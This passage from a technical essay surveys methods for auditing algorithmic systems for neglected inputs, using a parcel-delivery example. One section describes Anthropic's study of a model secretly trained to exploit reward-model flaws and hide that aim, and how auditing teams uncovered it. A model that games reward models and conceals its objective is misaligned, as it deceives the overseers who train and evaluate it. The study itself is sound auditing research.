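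3. For each instruction, the team asks how it could contribute to a loss. The possibilities are that the controller fails to give the instruction, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. The team works out how the harmful instruction could come about, including through feedback that is wrong or missing.

By asking in the third step about instructions that continue too long, the team could find that a demanding route may be fine on Monday but dangerous on the fifth day in a row. The diagram helps with the fourth step because it shows minutes flowing back from the vans to the operations team, but no line from the garage's repair log to anybody who chooses routes, and no feedback at all about fatigue.

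STPA is well suited to finding ignored outcomes because the team must name the losses before it looks at the objective. But the team again has to write this list unaided, and if nobody mentions noise in side streets as a loss, the team won't consider it in the rest of the analysis. HAZOP is more likely to find a neglected input, since it makes the team go through the information each part of the system receives. Using both takes more time and will produce many candidates that turn out not to matter.

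### Going through the designers' choices

An auditor can also list what the system may have left out by reviewing the choices its designers made when they turned a real problem into an optimisation. Laufer and colleagues sort these choices into modelling, measurement, computing and application, and describe problems that arise at each stage. Leaving a value out of the objective is the most obvious of these problems.

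Designers often split a large problem into parts and treat the solution to one part as a fixed input to the next, so the system may leave out how the parts affect each other. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a transport authority that first decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then decides what toll to charge, although each choice changes the traffic that the other depends on. The parcel firm might have one program that loads the vans and another that plans the routes. Neither program would then include the option of giving a tired driver fewer parcels. The auditor should ask what each program treats as fixed and whether anybody is responsible for changing it.

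Another question is whose interests the objective represents. People downstream from a factory may suffer from its pollution without knowing that a decision at the factory caused it. For the parcel firm, the equivalent might be residents of a quiet street that the program has started using as a short cut.

Measurement error is a less obvious source of candidates. When financial firms began to use optimisation to choose investments, the results were often worse than those of human managers, or even of putting the same amount into every asset. Laufer and colleagues cite the explanation that the assets with the highest estimated returns also tended to have the largest errors in those estimates, so the optimiser put too much money into assets whose returns had been overestimated. Similarly, a route planner that compares a thousand routes and chooses the one with the shortest forecast will tend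 to choose routes whose time it has underestimated. The auditor can therefore add to her list anything that might make a forecast too optimistic.

At the computing stage, engineers may replace a hard problem with an easier one that allows more solutions, or accept an approximate answer without knowing how far it is from the best one. The auditor should check whether they dropped a rule that appears in the design documents. At the application stage, she should ask whether the system's decisions affect future data. For example, a predictive policing program sends officers to places where police recorded crime in the past, which can lead them to record more crime there.

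Laufer and colleagues don't claim that their categories cover every possible harm. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a much more detailed list for a narrower purpose. Firms can now describe a planning problem in ordinary language and have a language model write the mathematical formulation and the code. Experts in operations research catalogued 83 types of error in these formulations and code. For example, the language model may change "exactly two" to "at most two", or drop a constraint.

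A test that checks only the answer can miss a dropped constraint. Suppose the delivery program lost its limit on shift length. In a quiet week, when every good route finishes within the limit anyway, it would choose the same routes as before, and the error would show up only in a busy period such as December. Li and colleagues found that, for some language models, as many as 31.1% of the formulations that gave the correct optimal value still contained some kind of error.

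Their detector, OptArgus, divides the catalogue among four specialised checkers for objectives, variables, constraints and code. They examine both what the formulation contains and what the problem description implies it should contain. The researchers tested OptArgus on 484 correct formulations, 1,266 with deliberate errors, and 6,292 expert-labelled outputs from language models. It raised fewer false alarms than a single model that checked everything in one pass, and it was better at detecting naturally occurring errors. This is some evidence for dividing an audit into specialised checks, although Li and colleagues built both detectors and the benchmark around their own catalogue. OptArgus also relies on the problem description as its standard, so if the description of the delivery problem doesn't mention stairs, it has no basis for reporting that they are missing.

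### Complaints and incident reports

If a driver complained about fifth-floor flats, the auditor would add stairs to her list. She can also find omissions in incident reports, which describe harms that have already happened, and public collections such as the AI Incident Database cover failures at other organisations. In these reports, she should look for facts that the people involved thought important but that the system has no input for.

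People complain only if they notice a harm, connect it with the system and believe that complaining is worthwhile. A driver with back pain may blame his age. The drivers who found the routes hardest may already have left. A patient who isn't offered extra care because of a low risk score probably doesn't know that the score exists. So a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an outcome is fine, particularly if it gets worse slowly.

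People are also more likely to notice something wrong than something missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. A patient who read such a note could see immediately that it was wrong. The audit also found notes that left out allergies or medications, and a patient could easily miss the omission.

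The auditor can partly correct for this by asking for information instead of waiting for complaints. She could ask drivers what they would warn a new colleague about and interview people who have left the firm, though their answers would still cover only what they had noticed.

### Asking a language model what is missing

There is good evidence that language models are much worse at noticing what is absent than at checking what is present. A model may therefore be unreliable when an auditor gives it interviews, manuals and design documents and asks what the system leaves out. Some auditors already use models for a related task, suggesting inputs to vary in paired tests.

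In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on a very easy version of the task. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of changes to software, then gave each model the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could solve this by comparing the two. The best model reached an average $F_1$ of 71.2%, and none scored above 40% on the software changes.

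For comparison, the researchers tested three of the models on documents where they had inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of removing lines. The models found nearly all of the inserted lines in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the software changes. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average. So the difficulty of finding omissions wasn't simply due to the length of the documents or the number of changes.

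Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on different parts of its input. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no text for the model to attend to. When they put the words "missing line" in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This supports the explanation, but an auditor can't use the same fix, because she would need to know where the gaps were to mark them.

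Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone looking for a single omission. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better on this test. Fu and colleagues caution that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, because their test covers only deleted text and gives the model the original to compare.

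### Testing judges on clinical notes

The study by Fox and colleagues is closer to what an auditor faces, because a scribe's note can be checked only against the transcript of the consultation, not against a complete original. The usual quality check is a "judge", a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In published audits by people, omissions make up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes, so it matters whether a judge can detect them.

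To find out, the researchers needed notes with a known gap. Doctors' notes were unsuitable as a standard because all 98 that they checked against the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. They therefore used language models to extract a sheet of facts from each transcript and to repair the notes until they matched. Then they copied each repaired note and changed one thing in the copy. Deleting a fact was difficult because clinical notes often state the same fact more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification.

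The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each consisting of a clean note and a flawed twin. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact that the transcript establishes. In the other 202, it contains an added or altered one. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which combine three choices:

- whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete
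- whether it answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10
- whether it answers once or eight times

Let $s_f$ be the judge's score for the flawed note and $s_c$ its score for the clean twin. The study's main measure, paired discrimination, is

$$D = P(s_f < s_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_f = s_c).$$

A judge that always ranks the flawed note lower scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

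Even these figures overstate how well a judge would do in practice, where it sees one note without the paired version. The yes-or-no design that asked about completeness eight times flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the clean notes. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

The researchers reworded the instructions and used an automated search to look for better ones. These changes mostly affected how readily the judges flagged any note, and did little to help them tell which notes had a gap. Google's Gemini, a judge from another family of models, showed the same difference between additions and omissions. But one design using Gemini caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, so the weakness varies between models.

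People may be no worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught the two about equally often. But they caught only a quarter to a third of each, so human review doesn't guarantee that omissions will be found.

### Replacing one open question with many closed ones

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. Asking whether anything is missing gives the judge nothing to look for, while asking whether the note records the patient's allergy to clindamycin does. Their full method has four steps:

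1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts in it, about 39 per consultation. It doesn't see the note, so the note's gaps cannot influence the list.
2. A second pass removes facts that are duplicates or that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest by severity.
3. For each remaining fact, a model checks whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
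4. The method flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A cheaper version puts the same procedure into one prompt. The prompt came from the automated search for better instructions and wasn't designed for this purpose. It performed poorly in that search because the judge had no room to work through a list before answering, but it worked once the researchers gave the judge that room. The prompt has the judge score each note from 0 to 10, and the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

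| Check | Notes with an omission that it flags | Clean notes that it flags | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Full method | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

If 100 of every 1,000 notes had an omission like those in the benchmark, the full method would flag about 25 of them and 24 of the other 900. The single prompt would flag about 37 of the notes with omissions and 56 of the others. Both would miss most of the omissions. The single prompt finds more, but a person has to reread more notes and gets no hint about what to look for. If each consultation has only one note, the full method costs about 45 cents a note, roughly ten times as much as the single prompt.

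A list of facts helps a judge more when it gives a separate verdict on each one. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the gain, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. An auditor should likewise record an answer for every candidate on her list and avoid combining them into a single coverage score.

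Both versions fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, an examination result may be missing from the examinations section while the doctor's conclusion still refers to it. The full method flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged 4 (7%), which is about how often it flags clean notes. These omissions can still matter, because in about 90% of these cases the surviving mention was under a different heading, and a doctor who looked only where the fact belonged would not find it.

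The rates also changed a great deal on 261 notes from real scribes. The full method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. For the single prompt, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on the second group may be correct, since the review could have missed things. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Anybody who adopts the method will need to set the threshold again on their own documents.

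Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and designed the full method themselves. They have published the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can check the results. There is little independent evidence so far. Fox, the lead author and a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the full method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which answer came from which, and agreed with the full method every time. Nobody outside the team has confirmed that practising doctors would consider the omissions in the benchmark to be failures.

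An auditor of the delivery program could use the interviews with drivers in place of the transcript. A model or a colleague would list every fact about the work that the drivers mention, without looking at the program's documentation. The auditor would then check each fact against the program's inputs and its objective. This should catch the stairs if any driver mentions them, but it cannot catch anything the interviews also omit, because they are the only source the program is compared with.

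The method was worse than ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, since an invented fact doesn't reduce the coverage of real ones. An audit therefore needs a check for errors as well as a check for omissions.

### Searching inside a model

If the optimiser is itself a language model, an auditor may be able to find candidates in its internal calculations. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, $x$. Individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rebuild $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

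$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The vector $b$ is a constant and each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of numbers. The non-negative weight $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many patterns at once, so most of the weights are zero for any given text. Researchers call the patterns features and interpret each one by reading the passages in which it is most active. They may find, for instance, that a feature responds to recipes.

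Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of whether such tools help people find something they were not told to look for. One team of researchers secretly gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an unwanted objective. They trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws. It also exploited flaws left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained it never to reveal this aim.

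Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first team had trained it. Three could examine the model and a sample of its training data, and the fourth had no access to the data. After a period of open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list the other things the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed. The auditors chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and wrote the opening of a confession for it to continue. The breakthrough came when the successful teams found the few training documents that described the flaws. They could then read the full list in the documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. Because somebody else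 had already listed the 52 flaws, these teams didn't have to think of them themselves.

A researcher on the best team achieved the fastest success, in 90 minutes, using sparse autoencoders. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the features it activated until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence would have worked equally well.

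The two approaches gave different results when the search began from the behaviour itself. Searching the data with an omelette recipe that strangely included chocolate returned only more recipes. But the features that were active while the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models. Researchers switched those features on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. An auditor who starts with an unexplained oddity could use features in the same way to find possible causes.

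Four teams and one model are a small sample, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. The auditors knew that something was wrong with the model, but a real auditor may not. The model's training data also included a few documents that explained everything it did wrong, an advantage that auditors of a real system probably won't have.

Active features are better suited to finding a hidden aim than a neglected input. They show which concepts the model is using, but an input the model never receives may have no active feature. An auditor would notice that a feature for stairs is missing only if she had already thought of stairs. Some neglected inputs might appear as active features that make no difference to the decision when she switches them off. But many features will make no difference for good reasons, so she would still have to work out which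 ones should have mattered.

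## Checking inputs that receive little weight

Some candidates on the auditor's list will be inputs that the system already receives but hardly uses, such as the delivery program's road-surface reading. For most of these inputs, the low weight is justified. To find the exceptions, the auditor has to measure each input's weight, work out why it is low and check whether the system does worse as a result.

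### Three measures of weight

The most direct measure of an input's weight is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. In a linear formula this is the coefficient $\beta_j$. For any other smooth system $f$ it is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$, which can differ from case to case.

Another measure is permutation importance, which *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring importance, traces to work by Breiman in 2001. The auditor takes a set of past cases, shuffles one input's values among them and sees how much worse the forecasts become. If $X^{(j)}$ stands for the inputs after she has shuffled the $j$th one, the rise in squared error is

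$$I_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X^{(j)}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

For a linear model whose errors are uncorrelated with the input, permuting $X_j$ raises the squared error by $2\beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)$ on average, a result that *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) also derives. An input that hardly varies therefore scores close to zero even if its coefficient is large.

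The third measure, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It takes the gap between the output for one case and the average output, and divides this gap among the $n$ inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in the set $S$ keep the values they have in this case and the others vary. Then

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big).$$

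The auditor fixes the inputs one at a time, notes how much the average output changes when she fixes input $j$, and averages that change over every possible order. SHAP is the best-known method for estimating this average change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to vary the inputs not yet fixed. The interventional version draws them from all cases, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the values already fixed.

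Suppose a program forecasts a route's travel time in minutes as $60 + 10q + 20w$, where $q$ is traffic and $w$ is rainfall in centimetres, both measured as differences from their averages. Traffic has a standard deviation of 1 and rainfall has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, because people drive more when it rains. On one route, $q = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, so the forecast is 72 minutes.

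| Measure | Traffic | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 10 | 20 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 200 | 8 |
| Shapley value, interventional | 10 | 2 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Rainfall's coefficient is twice as large as traffic's, though this would change if the firm measured rain in millimetres. Measured by shuffling, traffic is 25 times as important as rainfall. The conditional Shapley values are almost equal because each input is a good guide to the other. If the auditor fixes traffic first, she expects rainfall of 0.09, and the average output rises from 60 to 71.8 minutes, an increase of 11.8. If she fixes rainfall first, the average rises to 71, and fixing traffic then adds only 1 minute. Traffic's conditional Shapley value is the mean of 11.8 and 1, which is 6.4 minutes.

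*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two versions depends on the application. The interventional version describes the model, and the conditional version describes relationships in the data. An auditor looking for neglected inputs should start with the interventional version. If the program ignored rainfall, with a coefficient of zero, the conditional version would still credit rainfall with 4.5 of the remaining 10 minutes.

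When inputs are correlated, the interventional version and shuffling both feed the program combinations that rarely occur, such as a dry day with the traffic of a rainstorm. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots an example in which many of these artificial cases lie well outside the training data. A linear formula behaves predictably there, but a more flexible model may not. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and propose three replacements in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. An older remedy, which *xplainfi* also covers, is to draw the new values from cases that resemble the original in every other respect. This lowers the scores in the example to 38 for traffic and 1.5 for rainfall, since each input adds little information beyond the other.

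### Why a weight is low

An input may have a low weight because it is irrelevant, like the colour of the vans.

An input may also receive little weight because it is redundant. Suppose the parcel firm buys a second traffic feed that nearly always agrees with the first. A program can forecast equally well using either, so one may end up with almost no weight, and chance may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. They also report that importance rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. They are independent researchers and conducted the survey themselves, but an auditor can easily check for the problem by having the firm train its model several times. They recommend averaging the importance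 scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting correlated inputs as tied when the averages don't separate them.

Ignoring a redundant input does no harm while it agrees with the input being used. But if a program has learned to ignore one of its two traffic feeds, it will make bad forecasts when the other breaks down, even though the ignored feed still supplies good data.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds, across 24 datasets, that accurate models of different types also differ in which inputs matter. It proves that more data won't remove this difference if the true relationship includes an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. The paper describes when the difference persists, but doesn't claim to explain every case.

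An input can also receive little weight because it varied little in the training data, as in the parcel firm's case. Suppose the surface sensors give a reading from 0 (smooth and dry) to 10 (icy or full of deep potholes), and the firm fitted its formula to routes from June to August, when nearly all the readings were between 0 and 2. Vans hardly slow down in that range, so $\beta_s$ came out at 0.05 minutes per point. That estimate is fair for the summer, but it can't show how much a reading of 8 would slow a van, because the data contained no such reading.

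Even if the effect of surface were the same at every reading, summer data would measure it poorly. With $n$ routes and a single input, the standard error of a fitted slope is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\,\operatorname{sd}(X)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the unexplained variation. If the input varies a tenth as much, the error is ten times as large. The auditor should therefore ask for the confidence interval as well as the coefficient. A coefficient near zero with a wide interval means that the firm doesn't know the effect.

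Finally, an easier input may crowd out a useful one during training. Consider a network that learns to predict whether a route will run late ($y = 1$) or not ($y = -1$) from the score $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$, and each step changes $w_2$ in proportion to

$$\frac{y\,x_2}{1 + e^{yz}}.$$

At the start, $yz = 0$ and the denominator is 2. Once the network predicts well enough that $yz = 5$, the denominator is about 149, so almost nothing is left to drive further learning about $x_2$.

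Suppose both inputs predict lateness perfectly, but the first has a stronger signal, with $x_1 = 5y$ and $x_2 = y$. If both weights start at zero, $w_1$ is always five times $w_2$. By the time $yz$ reaches 5, the first input contributes 4.8 and the second 0.2. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Simplicity bias is the related tendency of neural networks to rely on simple patterns and neglect more complicated ones that predict equally well. In both cases, the neglected input would help on days when the easy one is wrong. The delivery formula is less vulnerable if the firm fitted it by ordinary least squares, which solves for all the coefficients at once.

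### Do the errors depend on the input?

An auditor can't tell from a near-zero weight alone what caused it. She can learn more from the residuals, $Y - f(X)$, which are the actual outcomes minus the system's predictions. If the system is right to neglect an input, knowing that input shouldn't help her predict the system's errors.

More precisely, let $Z$ be any recorded information, whether or not the system uses it, and let $h$ be a function of $Z$. The auditor checks whether

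$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,h(Z)\big] = 0.$$

If this holds for every $h$, the forecasts are right on average at every value of $Z$. If it fails for some $h$, the neglected information could have improved the forecasts, because adding a small multiple of $h(Z)$ with the right sign would reduce the squared error.

At the parcel firm, the auditor collects 100 routes from January, 20 of which used roads in poor condition. The firm adjusts the constant $\alpha$ every month so that the overall average residual of its forecasts is zero. She also compares red vans with white ones to check an input she expects to be irrelevant.

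| Group | Routes | Average residual (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor surface | 20 | +24 |
| Good surface | 80 | −6 |
| Red vans | 50 | +1 |
| White vans | 50 | −1 |

If $h$ equals 1 for a poor surface and 0 otherwise, the average product is $0.2 \times 24 = 4.8$ minutes, not zero. Bad roads add 30 minutes to a route in January. The monthly correction has spread this over all the drivers, so those on good roads now have 6 minutes too many and those on bad roads have 24 too few. If residuals within each surface group have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the standard error of the 30-minute difference is

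$$15\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{80}} = 3.75,$$

so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 2-minute difference between red and white vans is well within the noise.

The auditor must use fresh data for this test because least squares makes the residuals in the training data exactly uncorrelated with every input in the formula, including the surface reading. On the firm's own summer routes, the test with $h(Z) = s$ would give zero even if the formula were badly wrong about winter. Other choices of $h$ can reveal a curved relationship or an interaction in the training data, but not what happens on ice if the data contain no ice.

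The redundant traffic feed would also pass a test on fresh data, as long as the two feeds still agree. To find out whether neglecting it is risky, the auditor needs residuals from days when the feeds disagreed. The same applies to an input that the system passed over for an easier one.

A failure shows that the input carries useful information, but it doesn't show why. Roads in poor condition may also be steep, and the hills could be causing the delay. The test also uses only averages. If bad roads made some routes much faster than forecast and others much slower, the average residual could still be zero, so the auditor should also compare the spread of the residuals.

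The test's main limitation is that it covers only the outcome the program predicts. In summer, the surface reading would pass the test while the suspensions wore out. For some systems, the auditor can't compute the residuals because nobody observes the outcome for every case.

### Letting an algorithm search the residuals

The auditor compared good and bad roads because road surface was on her list. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use a learning algorithm to choose the comparison. They study systems that output a probability $f(X)$ for an event $Y$ that either happens or doesn't, such as a route running late. Given a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of functions with values between −1 and 1, the system is multiaccurate to within $\alpha$ if

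$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\,(f(X) - Y)\big] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ contains both a group's indicator and its negative, the tests limit both overprediction and underprediction for that group. Passing every conceivable test would require learning the outcome exactly, which is impossible from a small sample, so $\mathcal{C}$ has to consist of patterns that a fairly simple algorithm could learn.

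An audit of this kind has three steps:

1. The auditor gathers fresh cases with known outcomes and calculates $f(X) - Y$ for each.
2. She trains a simple model $h$ on some of the cases to predict these errors. Kim and colleagues use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps coefficients small, and decision trees.
3. On the remaining cases, she checks whether the average of $h(X)(f(X) - Y)$ exceeds $\alpha$. If it does, the system fails, and $h$ describes where it goes wrong.

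A decision tree trained on the January routes would probably split first on road surface. It might also show that the worst delays occur on bad roads before eight in the morning, a combination the auditor might not have thought to test.

The algorithm can sometimes detect the effect of an input that nobody recorded. Kim and colleagues tested their method on recognising gender in photographs, a partly synthetic medical diagnosis task and income prediction. Correcting the errors it found improved accuracy for minority groups, even though the algorithm didn't receive group membership as an input. This works if other features in the data correlate with the missing one. An auditor who gives the algorithm postcodes might find that routes in three districts always run late. She could then ask the drivers on those routes why, and learn that the cause is stairs.

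Small groups get much weaker protection. Suppose a group makes up a share $\gamma$ of all cases, and some function in $\mathcal{C}$ matches the pattern of outcomes within that group with an average discrepancy of at most $\tau$. Kim and colleagues prove that a multiaccurate system then makes the wrong yes-or-no prediction for at most

$$\frac{2(\alpha + \tau)}{\gamma}$$

of the group. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.04$, the limit is 20% for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up a tenth, it is 100%, which is no guarantee at all. The system may still do well for the smaller group, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

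A flexible algorithm will also find patterns in noise if the sample is small. Kim and colleagues observe that their method eventually overfits, so the third step needs cases that the second didn't use. The sample also has to represent the conditions that matter, because an algorithm won't learn about January from routes driven in July.

### When the auditor has only scores and outcomes

An outside auditor who can't run the system might still have a file of past cases with the system's scores, the outcomes and some of the inputs. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) use such data to train two transparent models on the same inputs. The mimic model predicts the system's score, and the outcome model predicts what happened. Each model makes its prediction by adding up curves, one for each input, so the auditor can compare the curves directly. If an input's curve is flat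 in the mimic model but not in the outcome model, the input helps predict the outcome but the system doesn't appear to use it.

Tan and colleagues tested this on data from the Chicago police, who scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said they used eight. The mimic model gave weight to only those eight, which matched the police account. The outcome model also gave some weight to the other eight, so the score left out information that could have improved it. However, two of the unused inputs were race and sex, which the police had emphasised they left out on purpose. Before recommending that a system use a neglected input, an auditor should therefore ask whether someone chose to leave it out.

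The comparison can mislead if the system used inputs that the auditor's file lacks. If one of those inputs also helps to predict the outcome, both of the auditor's models will tend to make large errors on the same cases. Tan and colleagues therefore propose testing whether $|\hat S - S|$ and $|\hat O - O|$ are positively correlated, where $S$ is the system's score, $O$ is the outcome, and $\hat S$ and $\hat O$ are the two models' predictions.

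For COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the three other systems in the study, the upper limit was no higher than 0.03. ProPublica got its data from a Florida county through a public records request and may not have received every input used to calculate the scores. The mimic models' errors also suggest that some inputs were missing. None of these models, however flexible, had a typical error below about 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, and training on another 3,000 people reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98.

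The test detects a missing input only if the system uses it *and* it predicts the outcome. It would therefore miss stairs. The outcome model would make errors on tall buildings, but the mimic model could still copy the delivery program perfectly, because the program doesn't use stairs either. The test can show whether the auditor's file is good enough to study the system, but not whether the file and the system are missing the same input.

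The test can also raise a false alarm. Both models learn from the same cases, so both may do badly on groups that are rare in the data. In the COMPAS data, only 3% of people were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% were over 70. Large errors in these groups could produce a positive correlation even if no input is missing. An auditor could check for this by repeating the test without the rare groups.

### Watching neglected inputs over time

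The residual test would have found the problem in January if somebody had run it then. Between audits, a firm can automatically compare recent inputs with the training data and raise an alert when they differ. With hundreds of inputs, some will change every week, so the firm may rank the alerts by each input's importance to the model.

This ranking hides the changes that an auditor of neglected inputs needs to see. Suppose the average surface reading rises by 4 points in winter while average traffic rises by 0.3. With a coefficient of 0.05 for surface and, say, 10 for traffic, the surface change adds 0.2 minutes to the forecast and the traffic change adds 3. The traffic alert goes to the top of the list and nobody reads the surface alert. But the surface coefficient came from summer routes, and the surface alert warns that those routes may no longer be a good guide.

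Monitoring attributions instead of inputs has the same weakness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops this approach for systems whose outcomes aren't yet known. In a linear formula, the interventional Shapley value of the surface reading is $\beta_s(s - \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average reading. With $\beta_s$ at 0.05, a reading 8 points above average contributes only 0.4 minutes, so a large change in the roads would hardly change the attributions.

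For inputs with little weight, the firm should track quantities that don't depend on the weight:

- *Range.* What share of this month's readings falls outside the range that covered 99% of the training data? In the January sample, all 20 routes on bad roads would.
- *Variance.* How does the variance compare with that of the training data? If the summer readings were spread evenly between 0 and 2, their variance was about 0.3. If the January readings were 8 on bad roads and 1 on good ones, their variance was 7.8.
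- *Relation to the residuals.* What slope does the firm get if it regresses this month's residuals on the input? With those January readings, it is 4.3 minutes per point, when the program's own coefficient is 0.05.

The firm can check range and variance as soon as the first frost arrives, before any driver runs late. These checks show only that conditions have changed, and the change may not matter. The slope shows whether it matters, but the firm has to wait for the outcomes, which takes a day for deliveries and may take years for loans.

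Tracking every input in this way produces false alarms. With 500 inputs and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the firm should expect about 25 a month even if nothing has changed. It could investigate only those inputs that have left their training range and whose relation to the residuals persists in a second batch of data. That would still miss an input whose meaning changes while its range stays the same, unless the change shows up in the residuals. For instance, a supplier might replace the sensors with a cheaper model that reads low.

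### How far to trust a low weight

In the linear delivery formula, a coefficient of zero means the program doesn't use the input. In a more complex system, an apparently low weight is much weaker evidence that the input isn't used.

In language models and other networks that use attention, a small attention weight is not reliable evidence that the network neglects that part of the input. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) tested this with small artificial tasks in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*. Each example had nine segments, only one of which determined the correct label. The network weighted each segment and classified the weighted average. In two of the tasks, the trained network labelled everything correctly but gave the relevant segment the highest weight only about 67% of the time. In one of these, it had learned to treat one of the three classes as background,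 but the average still looked different for that class, so the classifier could recognise it.

Pandey and colleagues designed these tasks to illustrate failures, so the 67% doesn't measure how often attention misleads in practice. In a photo-captioning network, they found that the 20 most heavily weighted patches matched the location of the named object better than 20 random patches did, with average similarity scores of 0.43 and 0.24 (a perfect match would score 1). An auditor can use attention weights to decide what to test next, but a low weight doesn't show that the network ignored an input.

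Shapley values can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a program adds $20|u|$ minutes to a forecast, where $u$ measures how far the road temperature is from ideal and is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The program adds 10 minutes on average. On a day when $u = 0.5$, it also adds 10 minutes, so the Shapley value of temperature is zero. The program is still using temperature, since a change from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 2 minutes. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, conversely, irrelevant inputs can receive nonzero values.

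*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this problem. The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

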